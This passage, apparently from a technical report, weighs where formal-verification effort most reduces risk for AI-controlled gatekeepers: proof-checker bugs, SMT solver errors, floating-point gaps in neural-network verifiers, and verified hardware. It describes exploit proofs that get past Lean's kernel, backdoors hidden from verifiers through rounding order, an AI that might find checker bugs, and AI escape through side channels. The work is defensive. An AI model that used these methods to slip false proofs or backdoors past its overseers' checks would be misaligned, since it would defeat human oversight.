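The proof about con-leche still depends on the official Lean kernel, which checked it, so a bug there could in principle have let a mistake through. The proof also assumes that set theory is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency, so a proof about Lean's logic has to assume something from outside it. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, recall that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if standard set theory remains consistent when we also assume that there are infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are very large infinite sets. Operators face far more urgent risks than a contradiction in that extended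 theory.

A bug in the compiler or runtime is a more practical concern, since con-leche's theorem covers only its source code. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same algorithm. To fool both checkers, a false proof would have to exploit a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime and another in Rust's.

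An operator who uses Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, doesn't have to trust the compiler. Candle's developers compiled it with CakeML, the verified compiler that also produced programs for the Silver processor, and their soundness theorem covers the machine code. The operator still has to trust the processor, the memory and the operating system. Candle also can't read Lean proofs, so the AI would have to write its proofs in HOL Light's logic.

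### One day with the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the primes are distributed. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read in a day. But the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct the next day.

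They used four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on when to trust AI-written Lean code. The hypothesis has to be stated correctly, the code has to compile, the code has to prove that exact statement, and the proof has to be valid.

Checking the statement was the easy part, because Mathlib already contained a short, expert-vetted definition of the hypothesis. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that definition.

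To check the proof, people exported it as plain data so that malicious code hidden in the source couldn't interfere. Sutherland (2026) records in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that nanoda accepted the 62-gigabyte export after 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche after just over three minutes on 64. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they didn't support a data type the proof used. Newer versions did, and both checkers had accepted the proof by the time of the joint statement. Rubinstein (2026), at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that a separate check of 1,484,729 declarations found no errors.

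Sutherland also confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which ruled out one way to get a false proof accepted without exploiting the kernel. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a tiny, meaningless "proof" that Lean had marked as correct. It exploited a function for cutting up text whose compiled code disagreed with its mathematical definition. Lean lets users prove some statements by running compiled code, but lists this reliance as an extra axiom. Alpöge's files were built with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the bug, so successful compilation alone would have been weak evidence.

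Several people repeated the checks on different machines, so a random bit flip can't explain the result. A false proof would have passed only if several checkers had flaws that let it through, including two that have themselves been proved sound. The login gate's proof could be checked the same way before installation. The grid gatekeeper has only four seconds to check a proof, but a proof about one battery command should be far smaller than 62 gigabytes, and several checkers can run on it at the same time.

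### Solvers that answer without showing their work

Many verification tools use an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. To show that a command is safe, a tool gives the solver a formula meaning "the gatekeeper permits this command and the line overheats". If the solver reports that no values make the formula true, the tool reports that the command is safe, so an error in the solver's result can produce a false proof.

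These solvers contain hundreds of thousands of lines of heavily optimised code, all of which can affect the answer. Researchers test them by fuzzing, or running them on huge numbers of generated inputs, but they need to know the right answers to recognise wrong ones. In *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) solved this problem by combining formulas. For example, some values satisfy both "x > 5" and "y < 3". Their method lets z stand for x + y and replaces some occurrences of x with z − y. The original values still work, so a solver that reports no solution must be wrong. In four months, the method found 45 confirmed bugs in Z3 and CVC4, two leading solvers, and 29 of them were soundness bugs.

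The same team then tried a simpler method, swapping operators in existing formulas, such as "greater than" for "at least", and comparing the solvers' answers. In a year they found 819 confirmed bugs, 184 of them soundness bugs. Coq's list of critical bugs, fixed and unfixed, has 55 entries covering about two decades. The comparison is unfair to the solvers, because nobody had searched for bugs in Coq as intensively, but a solver does have far more code in which a mistake can produce a wrong answer.

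Certificates remove most of this code from the trusted computing base. If a solver finds values that satisfy a formula, anyone can check them by substitution. If it reports that no such values exist, it can output the steps of its proof for a small checker to verify. A solver bug then does little harm, because the checker rejects the certificate for a wrong answer. Certificates can be enormous, however. In 2016 Heule, Kullmann and Marek used a solver to settle a problem about Pythagorean triples, and the certificate took up 200 terabytes.

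A certificate proves only that the formula has no solution. If the tool that wrote the formula left out a condition, the certificate will be valid, but the command may be dangerous. The three tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in IronFleet were outside the part that handles proofs, so certificates would not have caught them.

### Neural networks in the wrong arithmetic

Developers can try to verify a neural network once, before deployment, instead of checking each action. Verifiers typically check whether any small change to an input can alter the network's decision. They do this by bounding the output of each layer or by turning the whole network into constraints for a solver. Most treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so the chip rounds the result of nearly every operation.

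In the standard 32-bit format, a number has 24 significant binary digits. Just above 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, the format can represent only even whole numbers, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Suppose that the last step of a network adds 16,777,216, 1, −16,777,216 and −0.5. The exact sum is 0.5, but the computed result depends on the order:

((16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216) − 0.5 = −0.5

((16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1) − 0.5 = 0.5

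If a positive score means "stop discharging the battery", a verifier using real-number arithmetic can correctly prove that the score is positive, while the deployed network computes −0.5 and the battery keeps discharging.

Trained networks rarely add numbers of such different sizes, but smaller rounding errors can change a decision when the score is close to zero. The order of addition also varies, because GPU software divides a long sum among many circuits in a way that can depend on the chip, the software version and the number of inputs it processes together.

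The chip rounded as its designers intended, and a verified processor would also have produced −0.5. The proof may also be correct, but it describes a different computation from the one that ran. The failure therefore comes from a mismatch between the verifier and the hardware, and improving either one alone will not fix it.

Attackers can exploit rounding errors in floating-point arithmetic. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard searched for images that a verifier had barely certified as safe from small changes, then found slightly changed versions that the real network misclassified. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues designed networks whose rounding errors misled a verifier that was supposed to give exact answers. They could use this method to hide a backdoor in any network without the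 verifier detecting it. Slightly perturbing the network's weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expected that other attacks would work.

Verifiers also have ordinary programming bugs, which are hard to detect because nobody knows the right answer to the hardest test problems. In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks with a known unsafe input inside the range under test and tried to hide that input from the usual search methods. Any verifier that certifies such a network is wrong. Tests on these networks exposed bugs in leading verifiers.

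A verifier without bugs can still fail. Many verifiers try to account for rounding by calculating an interval that is certain to contain the exact result. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity proved that this isn't enough. In the example above, a verifier that adds the numbers in the second order never has to round, so its interval contains only the exact result, 0.5, and misses the deployed network's output of −0.5. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in deployment. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An AI that designs or trains the network it wants certified could use the same trick.

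One remedy is to demand a safety margin. If a chip rounds each addition to the nearest available number, then for n numbers added in any order,

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (sum of the numbers' absolute sizes)

For the four numbers above, the limit is about 6, so a careful verifier would not certify a score of 0.5. For 1,000 numbers no larger than 1, the limit is about 0.06, which is small enough for many decisions. But errors grow as they pass through dozens of layers, so the total margin may become too large to be useful. Using the formula also requires knowing how the chip rounds. Fasi and colleagues (2021) had to run experiments to learn how the matrix units in NVIDIA's GPUs round, and found that they don't always round to the nearest number.

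Developers can instead verify the program with its exact floating-point operations, but current tools do this poorly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino et al., 2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 problems taken from neural-network code. On average, the tools solved 11% correctly and gave wrong answers on about 3%.

Networks that use only whole numbers avoid the ordering problem, because the order of addition doesn't change the result as long as the total fits in memory. But Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) proved that verifying such networks exactly is in general at least as hard as verifying their real-number counterparts, and probably harder.

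Certificates don't close this gap either. Researchers have added them to Marabou, a neural-network verifier, and built a verified checker for them. This protects against bugs in Marabou, but the certified theorem is still about a network that computes with real numbers.

### How much a small checker helps

With a small proof checker, the risk of accepting a proof that contains an accidental mistake is close to negligible. The mistake would have to be exactly the kind that the checker misses because of a bug in its kernel, and the Lean bugs of 2026 took deliberate work to exploit.

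A verifier's small size alone does not protect it from an AI that searches for flaws. Rushby thought an assessor could reduce the doubt about a verifier's soundness to 10⁻⁵. Yet Lean's official kernel had exploitable flaws in mid-July 2026, and people found several within weeks. HOL Light's much smaller kernel has a better record, but a false proof can also exploit flaws in the compiler or memory system beneath a kernel of any size.

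Requiring a second checker to agree helps more than Paulson suggests. He wrote in July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed, but Coq's list includes one. Tassi found missing universe constraints by running Coq's separate checker on a large mathematical library. Nanoda also rejected most of the false proofs that OpenAI's models constructed, but it accepted one, and an out-of-date copy accepted the Collatz "disproof". Two unverified checkers are therefore not enough for a gatekeeper under attack.

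Verified checkers make a much stronger case. Con-leche and con-ron came out only eleven weeks after Breitner's first experiment, whereas Carneiro's project to verify a Lean checker had already taken years. If a gatekeeper requires both con-leche and con-ron to accept a proof, the remaining faults that could let a false proof through are mostly in the compilers, the operating system and the machine. If Candle can be used, it removes the compiler as a source of such faults.

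None of this helps if a guarantee depends on a neural-network verifier that uses real-number arithmetic, or on a solver that produces no certificate. The grid gatekeeper avoids both problems if the AI has to supply a complete proof for each command. It should also drop the command and alert an engineer if one checker accepts a proof and another rejects it, since the disagreement may be the first sign that the AI has found a bug.

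## Where more verification effort reduces most risk

The evidence on the four gaps supports rough comparisons but not precise probabilities, so every input in the two examples below is an assumption. The examples can still show where to spend the next pound under the marginal-effort rule, and how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the answer.

### Two gates with assumed numbers

Suppose the grid gatekeeper runs for a year without a capable attacker targeting it. In that year, the specification gap has an assumed 3% chance of causing a failure, the world model 2%, the verifier 0.1% and the hardware 0.001%. The hardware figure is five times the earlier estimate of two wrong verdicts in a million years, which leaves some room for design errors.

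The login gate, by contrast, faces a strong attacker, such as a government's hackers. Here each figure is the assumed chance that the attacker gets in through that gap within a year. The figure is 0.2% for the one-sentence specification and 0.1% for the world model, which only has to cover messages. It is 0.5% for the verifier, because whoever supplies the login code might slip in a false proof, and 2% for the hardware.

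| Gap | Grid: assumed size | Grid: fall in F if halved | Login: assumed size | Login: fall in F if halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.0010 |
| World model | 0.02 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0005 |
| Verifier | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 0.0024 |
| Hardware | 0.00001 | 0.000005 | 0.02 | 0.0099 |

F, the chance that at least one gap fails, is about 0.050 for the grid and 0.028 for the login gate. On the grid, halving the specification gap would lower F roughly 1,500 times as much as eliminating the hardware gap, which would lower it by only about 0.00001.

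Hardware is the largest gap for the login gate, but a proof about the processor's design probably couldn't halve it, because memory disturbance, physical attacks and tampering would remain even if the proof also covered timing leaks. If the proof removes a third of the gap, F falls by about 0.0066, still 2.7 times as much as it would from halving the verifier gap.

The two examples differ in both task and attacker, and a hardware proof reduces risk the most only when the strong attacker targets the login gate. If that attacker targeted the grid instead, raising its hardware gap to 0.02 and its verifier gap to 0.005, a hardware proof would cut the risk by about 0.006. Halving the specification gap would cut it by 0.014, and halving the world-model gap by 0.009. The attacker would probably enlarge those two gaps as well, for example by altering the batteries' firmware. If nobody attacks the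 login gate, its hardware gap shrinks to roughly the grid's original one, and a hardware proof barely reduces the risk.

### What would change the ranking

Let p be the size of a gap, r the fraction of it that some measure removes, and c what the measure costs. Since Birnbaum importance is close to 1 for every gap here, work on the hardware (h) is a better buy than work on another gap (j) if

r_h × p_h ÷ c_h > r_j × p_j ÷ c_j

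Suppose for now that all measures take the same effort. A hardware proof would then reduce risk more than halving the grid's specification gap would only if the hardware gap exceeded about 0.044, which is 4,400 times the assumed value. Even if both estimates were wrong, with the specification gap ten times smaller and the hardware gap ten times larger, halving the specification gap would still reduce risk about 15 times as much as perfect hardware.

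The login gate's ranking is much more fragile. The verifier ranks above the hardware if the hardware gap is below 0.0075, the verifier gap is above 0.013, or the proof removes less than about an eighth of the hardware gap. Nobody can estimate a government's chance of breaking a processor to within a factor of three, so two competent assessors could easily disagree about which gap ranks first.

The ranking also depends on what the owner wants the gate to do. The 0.2% for the specification covers only mistakes in defining a valid credential, so a thief with a stolen password doesn't count as a failure. Ammann estimates that attacks that don't rely on phishing, other social engineering or supply-chain compromise account for only 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. If the owner wants to keep thieves out and puts the specification gap at 5%, halving that gap would remove nearly four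 times as much risk as the hardware proof. Physical security keys might halve it without any new proof.

### What proofs have cost

The measures require different amounts of effort. According to Ammann, verifying seL4's 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, and the CompCert compiler took about six person-years and 100,000 lines of Coq proofs.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein et al., 2014) reports the effort that went into seL4. Proving that the C code meets its specification took 20.5 person-years, the security proofs 4.1, the proof about the compiled program 2, and a speed optimisation 0.4. Nine of the 20.5 went into general tools, so Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to take eight person-years, including writing it. The abstract specification took four months. If AI had cut the rest of the work on the correctness proof by 99%, writing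 the specification would have taken more effort than everything else in that proof.

Comparable totals for processors are scarce. *AgentDV* (Goli, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes checking RTL designs as a major part of the effort to develop a modern chip. This suggests that a full proof would be expensive, but also that chipmakers already have large budgets for finding the same errors.

The effort of repeating seL4, eight person-years, serves here as a stand-in for the effort of a processor proof. Breitner's two verified proof checkers came out eleven weeks after his first experiment, or about a fifth of a person-year if one person worked on them throughout. If such checkers halve the login gate's verifier gap, they remove 0.0024, while the processor proof removes 0.0066. Per person-year, the checkers remove about 14 times as much, although the hardware gap is four times larger.

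### How far AI has cut the price

Those checkers were cheap largely because Claude did much of the work. The best-known early measurement of how well AI does this work is *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which gave nine models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Together, the models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for the Rust language) and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model succeeded. The best single model for each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively.

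Those scores are now badly out of date. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 could prove only 14% of the programs correct in VeriContest, a collection of Rust programming problems, with one attempt at each. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* that by October, Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems about 1,007 of these programs, at a median of $1.20 and 3.4 minutes each. They had translated the problems into Lean and allowed repeated attempts, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. But when Opus worked in the benchmark's own format on the 50 problems with the longest original proofs, it solved 49.

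Much cheaper models can do similar work. In *Eureka*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026) used an open-weight DeepSeek model to write both the programs and the proofs for AlgoVeri. It solved all 77 tasks for about nine cents each at list prices. On VERINA, where the programs were supplied, the same model completed the proofs for 188 of 189 tasks, for about six cents each.

Most of these programs are tiny. Bursuc and colleagues' tasks typically need fewer than 100 lines, and longer solutions were more likely to be wrong. In November 2026, *AutoSpec* tested eight coding agents on proofs about software, and all of them did worse on its harder tier. But agents have completed much larger projects, including the proof about the xv6 operating system. Ammann's call for proposals sets a target for teams of two to four people to build and verify a security component in six weeks, with up to £200,000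 of computing per eight-week cycle. Meeting that target would take less than half a person-year of labour.

AI is also doing more of the work in processor proofs. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) relied on engineers to work out the structure of its proof by hand. *CIll* (2026) used ChatGPT-5.2 to suggest helper statements for proofs about three small RISC-V cores. By July 2026, AI agents had written most of the proof scripts for *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026). That paper's processor has several cores and starts instructions before earlier ones have finished, as server processors do, so it is much closer to server hardware than the CHERIoT-Ibex.

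### Slower progress on specifications and models

AI improves quickly at proofs because a proof checker immediately shows whether an attempt has worked. No equivalent check exists for specifications. Serbanuta and colleagues' checker accepted all their proofs, but they could validate only 658 of their 1,007 translated specifications with test cases. They reviewed a sample of 40 from another 178 and found no errors, but experts had written or reviewed the original specifications, so AI didn't have to work out what the programs were for. When GPT-5.5 had to write VeriContest specifications from plain descriptions in May, it succeeded on 48%.

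A method can get a high proof score even when its specifications are very weak. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reran another team's method for producing verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for one set of problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the statement of what a correct answer must satisfy. For those programs, the verifier had confirmed only that they were well formed and would finish, not that their answers were right. The method's example prompt had no postcondition either, so the AI wasn't cheating. The paper's own system tied each program to a specification, yet 11–15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

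Specifications also leave out requirements that seem too obvious to write down. In *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), AI produced verified solutions to 75 easy contest problems, but 43 failed the contest's tests, all because they were too slow or used too much memory. The specifications described correct answers but didn't limit time or memory. Some of the slowness also came from converting the programs to Python. A verified grid gatekeeper with the same fault might take ten seconds to make a decision due in four, and the backup controller would end up running the grid.

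AI may already write most specifications well for simple tasks. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* reports that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a Lean benchmark, although the benchmark's own scoring accepted only 81.3% on the problems it could score properly. A login gate is more like these problems than a grid is.

Cheap proofs can improve specifications too. Klein and colleagues recommend proving that a specification has the properties its users want, and they did this for seL4's security. Their attempt to prove that the kernel's detailed design matched its abstract specification led to about 500 changes in the two documents, about half of them to fix bugs. Ganguly and colleagues' system disproved ten faulty benchmark statements for a total of 26 cents. But a failed proof can reveal only that a specification requires too much or contradicts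 itself, not that it requires too little, because requiring less makes the proof easier.

The multiprocessor project divided the work this way. Agents could change the steps of the proof freely, but needed human approval to change the specification. They found one error in the specification by constructing behaviour it should have ruled out. Later, an agent extending the specification got the order of memory writes wrong because it overlooked that a write can become visible before an earlier one.

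World models probably improve most slowly, because they need measurements as well as reasoning. An AI can write equations for a battery in minutes, but engineers need to test old batteries to learn how they behave after five years on the grid.

### What cheap proofs do to the ranking

If AI made processor proofs easier, hardware could again be the best place to spend verification effort on the login gate. A processor proof that took only as much effort as Breitner's checkers would save 2.7 times as much. It could also be reused, since many organisations can run their login gates on the same processor design and share the work of proving it.

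Even a much cheaper processor proof would barely change the grid's ranking. At an assumed £150,000 per person-year, the proof would cost £1.2 million. If AI cut that by 99%, to £12,000, a £100,000 review that halved the specification gap would still save more than 500 times as much per pound. The proof would be better value only if it cost each operator less than about £22, for example if about 560 gatekeepers shared the £12,000.

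At that price, each operator might as well pay for it, but F would fall by only 0.000003 from about 0.050. When proofs become almost free, operators should prove whatever they can, and most of the remaining risk will be in the specification, the world model and the physical parts of the hardware gap.

### Cheaper protection for the hardware

An operator can also shrink the hardware gap without proving anything about the processor. The simplest way is to repeat each check on a second server with a processor from another manufacturer. This takes little extra computing. In Ganguly and colleagues' single-agent runs, all the calls to Lean took only 9% of the time, while the AI model took 86%.

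Suppose the second server costs £10,000 and removes 90% of the grid gatekeeper's hardware gap. The gap falls to one in a million, and a hardware proof could then remove about a third of what remains. The £100,000 review saves about 170 times as much per pound as the server, but the server is far better value than a £1.2 million proof that would have saved less.

Engineers can also account for hardware design errors in the software's proof, but only errors that someone has already found. Klein and colleagues noticed that one of their development boards often sent interrupts (signals that make the processor pause its current task) that their hardware model ruled out. They explain that if the model were changed slightly to include this fault, engineers could prove that the kernel raises an alarm when it happens.

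Duplicate machines need regular restarts to hold off attackers. Restarting both from clean copies every hour would raise the average time an attacker needs to defeat them from about 20 hours, the earlier estimate, to about 110 hours, even if the attacker works on both at once. Duplication doesn't protect secrets, though, because an attacker can steal a password file from either machine. If logins use public keys instead of passwords, the machines store only the public keys, which a thief can't use to log in.

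Simplicity and isolation help more. A login gate that runs on its own machine is much harder to attack with Spectre or Rowhammer. The operator can also choose a simple processor that doesn't run instructions early, or switch off some features that attackers exploit. When Klein and colleagues analysed seL4's response times, they disabled branch prediction, the feature behind many Spectre attacks, partly because the manual didn't describe it well enough. Disabling it slows many programs, but a login check has little computation to do.

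To estimate how much such measures might achieve, we can split the login gate's 2% hardware gap equally among three sources of risk: design flaws and timing leaks, memory disturbance, and physical attacks and tampering. We assume that a simple, dedicated machine removes 80% of each of the first two risks, and that a locked room and careful purchasing remove half of the third.

| Source of hardware risk | At first | After the cheap measures | After a hardware proof as well |
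|---|---|---|---|
| Design flaws and timing leaks | 0.0067 | 0.0013 | 0 |
| Memory disturbance | 0.0067 | 0.0013 | 0.0013 |
| Physical attacks and tampering | 0.0067 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
| Total (rounded) | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.005 |

The low-effort measures lower F by about 0.014, more than twice the 0.0066 that the hardware proof would have achieved alone. With those measures in place, the proof lowers F by only 0.0013. Halving the verifier gap lowers it by 0.0025, so that now reduces risk more than the hardware proof does.

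The best place for more verification effort may change, since anyone can already use the verified checkers. If they reduce the verifier gap to 0.0005, the choice is between the hardware proof, which reduces risk by 0.0013, and halving the specification gap, which reduces it by 0.001. These are close enough that the choice depends on cost. But the largest remaining risk is physical attack, at 0.0033, and no proof about the processor's design reduces it. Better locks and tamper-evident cases may reduce the most risk for the money.

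These figures assume the operator controls the machine. On a rented cloud server, the operator may not be able to use the cheap measures. If so, the hardware gap stays near 2% and the proof still reduces risk by the full 0.0066.

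## The arguments for and against requiring verified hardware

Locks, dedicated machines and careful purchasing make an attack harder, but nobody can prove that they will stop it. Some researchers think these measures aren't enough when the attacker may be an AI system more capable than any human. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued for proving that the hardware is secure too.

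### Provably compliant hardware

Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal depends on "provable contracts", which are formal rules. Secure hardware checks that these rules are met before it lets a device act. Provably compliant hardware is any physical device that such a contract controls. A provably compliant GPU would run only programs that carry a proof that they meet the GPU's specification. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the hardware's rules to laws of physics, which software cannot break. They want a global standard for such devices. Nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories would get protection first, then GPUs and the factories that make them.

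On the grid, each battery could be provably compliant hardware. Its electronics would reject any command that lacked a valid proof, so an intruder couldn't bypass the gatekeeper by sending commands straight to the battery. The electronics would also have to resist tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors for temperature, pressure, movement and radiation, and cryptographic keys that the device erases when it detects an attack. They acknowledge that attackers could set off this defence on purpose to disable devices. That would be a serious weakness on a grid, which has no safe off state.

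They write in their introduction that proofs can be checked "with inexpensive, extremely reliable hardware". But they also write that the whole system's security depends on that hardware, and they list detecting tampering with it as an open problem. These statements are compatible if "reliable" refers to accidental faults, which hardly threaten the grid gatekeeper. The case for verifying the hardware therefore depends almost entirely on the threat from attackers.

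Tegmark (2023) set the strictest standard in his December talk, *Provably Safe AI*. He wants harm to be impossible according to the laws of physics, and thinks human-level AI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. His proposed law doesn't mention hardware, but no system could meet his physical standard if its chips might misbehave under attack.

### From a capable adversary to a proof

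The argument for requiring verified hardware has three premises:

1. A sufficiently capable adversary can reach every layer that nobody has proved secure.
2. The guarantee fails if any layer fails.
3. Nothing weaker than a proof limits what such an adversary can do.

If all three claims are true, the hardware needs a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro make each step of this argument. They quote a well-known lock-picker's remark that security is only as good as its weakest link, and conclude that physical security must be provable to withstand a superintelligent adversary.

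Ammann makes a milder case in her call for proposals. She argues that attackers can still operate in every layer below the verified one, and that AI will make those layers easier to attack. She wants to move proofs down from source code to compiled programs, then to the ISA and eventually to RTL, because each step removes whole classes of attack. In a footnote, she leaves physical side channels and supply-chain compromise to other defences. One of the call's example targets is a verified server for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, with the hardware and operating system out of scope. So ARIA would evidently fund and use such a server without waiting for a verified processor.

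### What the adversary can reach

Omohundro has qualified the claim that the adversary can reach every layer. In a reply to Hatfield-Dodds, he wrote that proofs about the software are enough if attackers can use only the digital channels that the designers provided. Guarding against physical attacks requires a model of the device and a proof that it is secure against a defined class of attackers. A login gate in a locked room might therefore need only software proofs, while batteries at unguarded sites would also need proofs that cover physical attacks.

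Rowhammer and Spectre complicate the distinction because they use only ordinary instructions but exploit physical effects or timing that the software's proof leaves out. In the comments on *Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), Omohundro says he expects a full solution to Rowhammer to need a formal model of the memory chip's materials and electromagnetism. Engineers could then identify all dangerous patterns of memory access and automatically rewrite programs to avoid them. So software proofs are enough against a remote attacker only if the chip meets its specification in everything the attacker can make it do.

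Operators can limit the channels available to an AI by running only their own programs on the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro could reply that a superintelligent AI would find a channel nobody had thought of. That may be true, but a hardware proof covers only the channels in its model, so an unknown channel would defeat the proof too. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) accepts that a superintelligent AI could probably escape a formally verified container through side channels, and recommends proofs as one of several layers of defence. According to the same essay, Omohundro would rather close the gap between the specification and the world than fully embrace layered defences.

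### Whether one failure is enough

If a gatekeeper has only one processor, any failed layer defeats the guarantee. The operator can use several gatekeepers instead of requiring a proof for every processor. If each battery requires approval from two of three different gatekeepers, an attacker who corrupts one of them can't release a command.

Tegmark and Omohundro are interested in this approach too. They cite John von Neumann's work on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, and want to extend it to networks of devices under attack. But von Neumann assumed that parts fail at random, so under attack the three machines would need different designs and frequent restarts. Someone would also have to secure the electronics in each battery that count the approvals, though these would be much simpler than a processor.

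### Whether only a proof will do

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that anything true in every model of a theory has a proof in that theory. They infer that, because computers have a finite number of states, any safety property without a proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find a way to do so.

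However, a violation can exist but be useless to an attacker. Suppose the login gate accepts a random 128-bit key. Nobody can prove that a stranger will never get in, because the stranger might guess the key, but the chance is about one in 3.4 × 10³⁸ per attempt. Provable contracts would also rely on digital signatures, which are secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard, and nobody has proved that they are.

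The theorem is also about whether a proof exists, not whether anyone has found it. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the paper in 2023, noted that failing to find a proof shows a system is unsafe only if the search was nearly exhaustive. He added that people may ask for a stricter property than they need, in which case a missing proof doesn't show that the system is dangerous. A cautious model of a chip could cause the same problem by allowing behaviour that the real chip never shows.

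Some weaker measures do limit a physical attacker. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of independent security blocks into each AI chip. The main type checks the cryptographic signature on a licence, to prevent unauthorised use of the chip. If an attacker had to disable 5,000 blocks at an assumed £50 each, unlocking one chip would cost £250,000. An error in the blocks' shared design could still let the attacker defeat them all at once, and Petrie suggests adding other types of block for robustness. A proof about one small block would also protect against such errors, and would probably be much easier than a proof about a whole processor.

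The argument that software alone is not enough is strongest when the adversary owns the machine. Governments might agree to limit what their AI chips can run and then try to cheat, and locks don't stop a cheat who has the key. In *Faster AI diffusion through hardware based verification*, an IFP essay, Ammann and Dalrymple consider using zero-knowledge proofs, which let one computer show another that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data. They find that these proofs still take far too much computation for AI, and warn that there are many cheap ways to tamper with monitoring unless the hardware itself is secure. But secure hardware can mean a tamper-resistant chip that experts have tested for years, so even this case doesn't show that the chip must be formally verified. Locks and inspections are still useful for a grid operator, who, unlike the cheating government, wants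 the gatekeeper to work.

### The case against

A critic of the requirement can argue that precision about hardware is wasted while larger risks remain unknown, that hardware proofs omit much of the hardware risk, and that the requirement would delay useful partial guarantees.

McCluskey's review supports the point about precision. He saw that a theorem prover can't observe hardware as well as it can read software, but thought this "a relatively minor issue", although he was uncomfortable with the paper's claims of mathematical certainty. He was much more worried that people would ask for the wrong safety properties. He was assessing a plan for controlling AI across society, with rules such as never helping terrorists to spread viruses, and for a rule like that the specification is surely the harder problem. His ranking doesn't apply to a login gate with a one-sentence specification.

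Ammann's programme thesis says that as proofs scale up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". This is a good reason to put more human effort into specifications. But the processor's behaviour is also a surrounding assumption until somebody proves it, so hardware could still be the next priority.

Experts in AI security seem to value secure hardware more than proofs. *AI Security Priorities* asked more than 20 of them to rank areas of work by importance. Hardware that protects data while a computer is using it came fourth, a tamper-resistant module for storing AI models came eighth, and formal verification came ninth. None of the three ranked in the top six for cost-effectiveness. The experts were ranking work on AI security in general, so this is only weak evidence about gatekeepers.

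Removing a 1% hardware risk still lowers the total risk by 0.98 percentage points if the other gaps add up to 2%, and by 0.8 points if they add up to 20%, so the operator benefits even without knowing how large those gaps are. The effort of verifying hardware is wasted only if the hardware risk was already tiny, as it is for a grid gatekeeper that nobody attacks, or if the same money would have removed more risk elsewhere.

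### How much a hardware proof omits

The critic is right that the usual proof that a chip's RTL design implements its ISA doesn't cover manufacturing defects, memory disturbance errors or tampering. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a hidden capacitor that charges a little each time a rare instruction runs and eventually opens a backdoor. The capacitor isn't in the RTL design, so a proof about that design would still succeed. They propose protecting the whole manufacturing process and designing chips that are easier to inspect.

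The chip project in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* shows the current limits of such proofs. In the design submitted in August 2026, only 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit) came from parts that Lean had checked. AI agents wrote the register-transfer-level (RTL) code for the rest. The project used automated solvers outside Lean to show that the final circuit matched the Verilog code, and it left semiconductor physics to another discipline.

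Omohundro would extend the models to physics, but he recognises how much they might have to cover. Mechanical engineers have good models of steel beams, for example, but an adversary who interferes with the beams' manufacture can make those models wrong. The formal model then has to include the ways its assumptions might fail. He accepts that every security claim is relative to a class of attackers, and for the most critical infrastructure he would include all agents that obey the laws of physics. A commenter with experience in cryptography doubted that anyone could define such attacks soon, because cryptographers had needed decades to define much simpler ideas.

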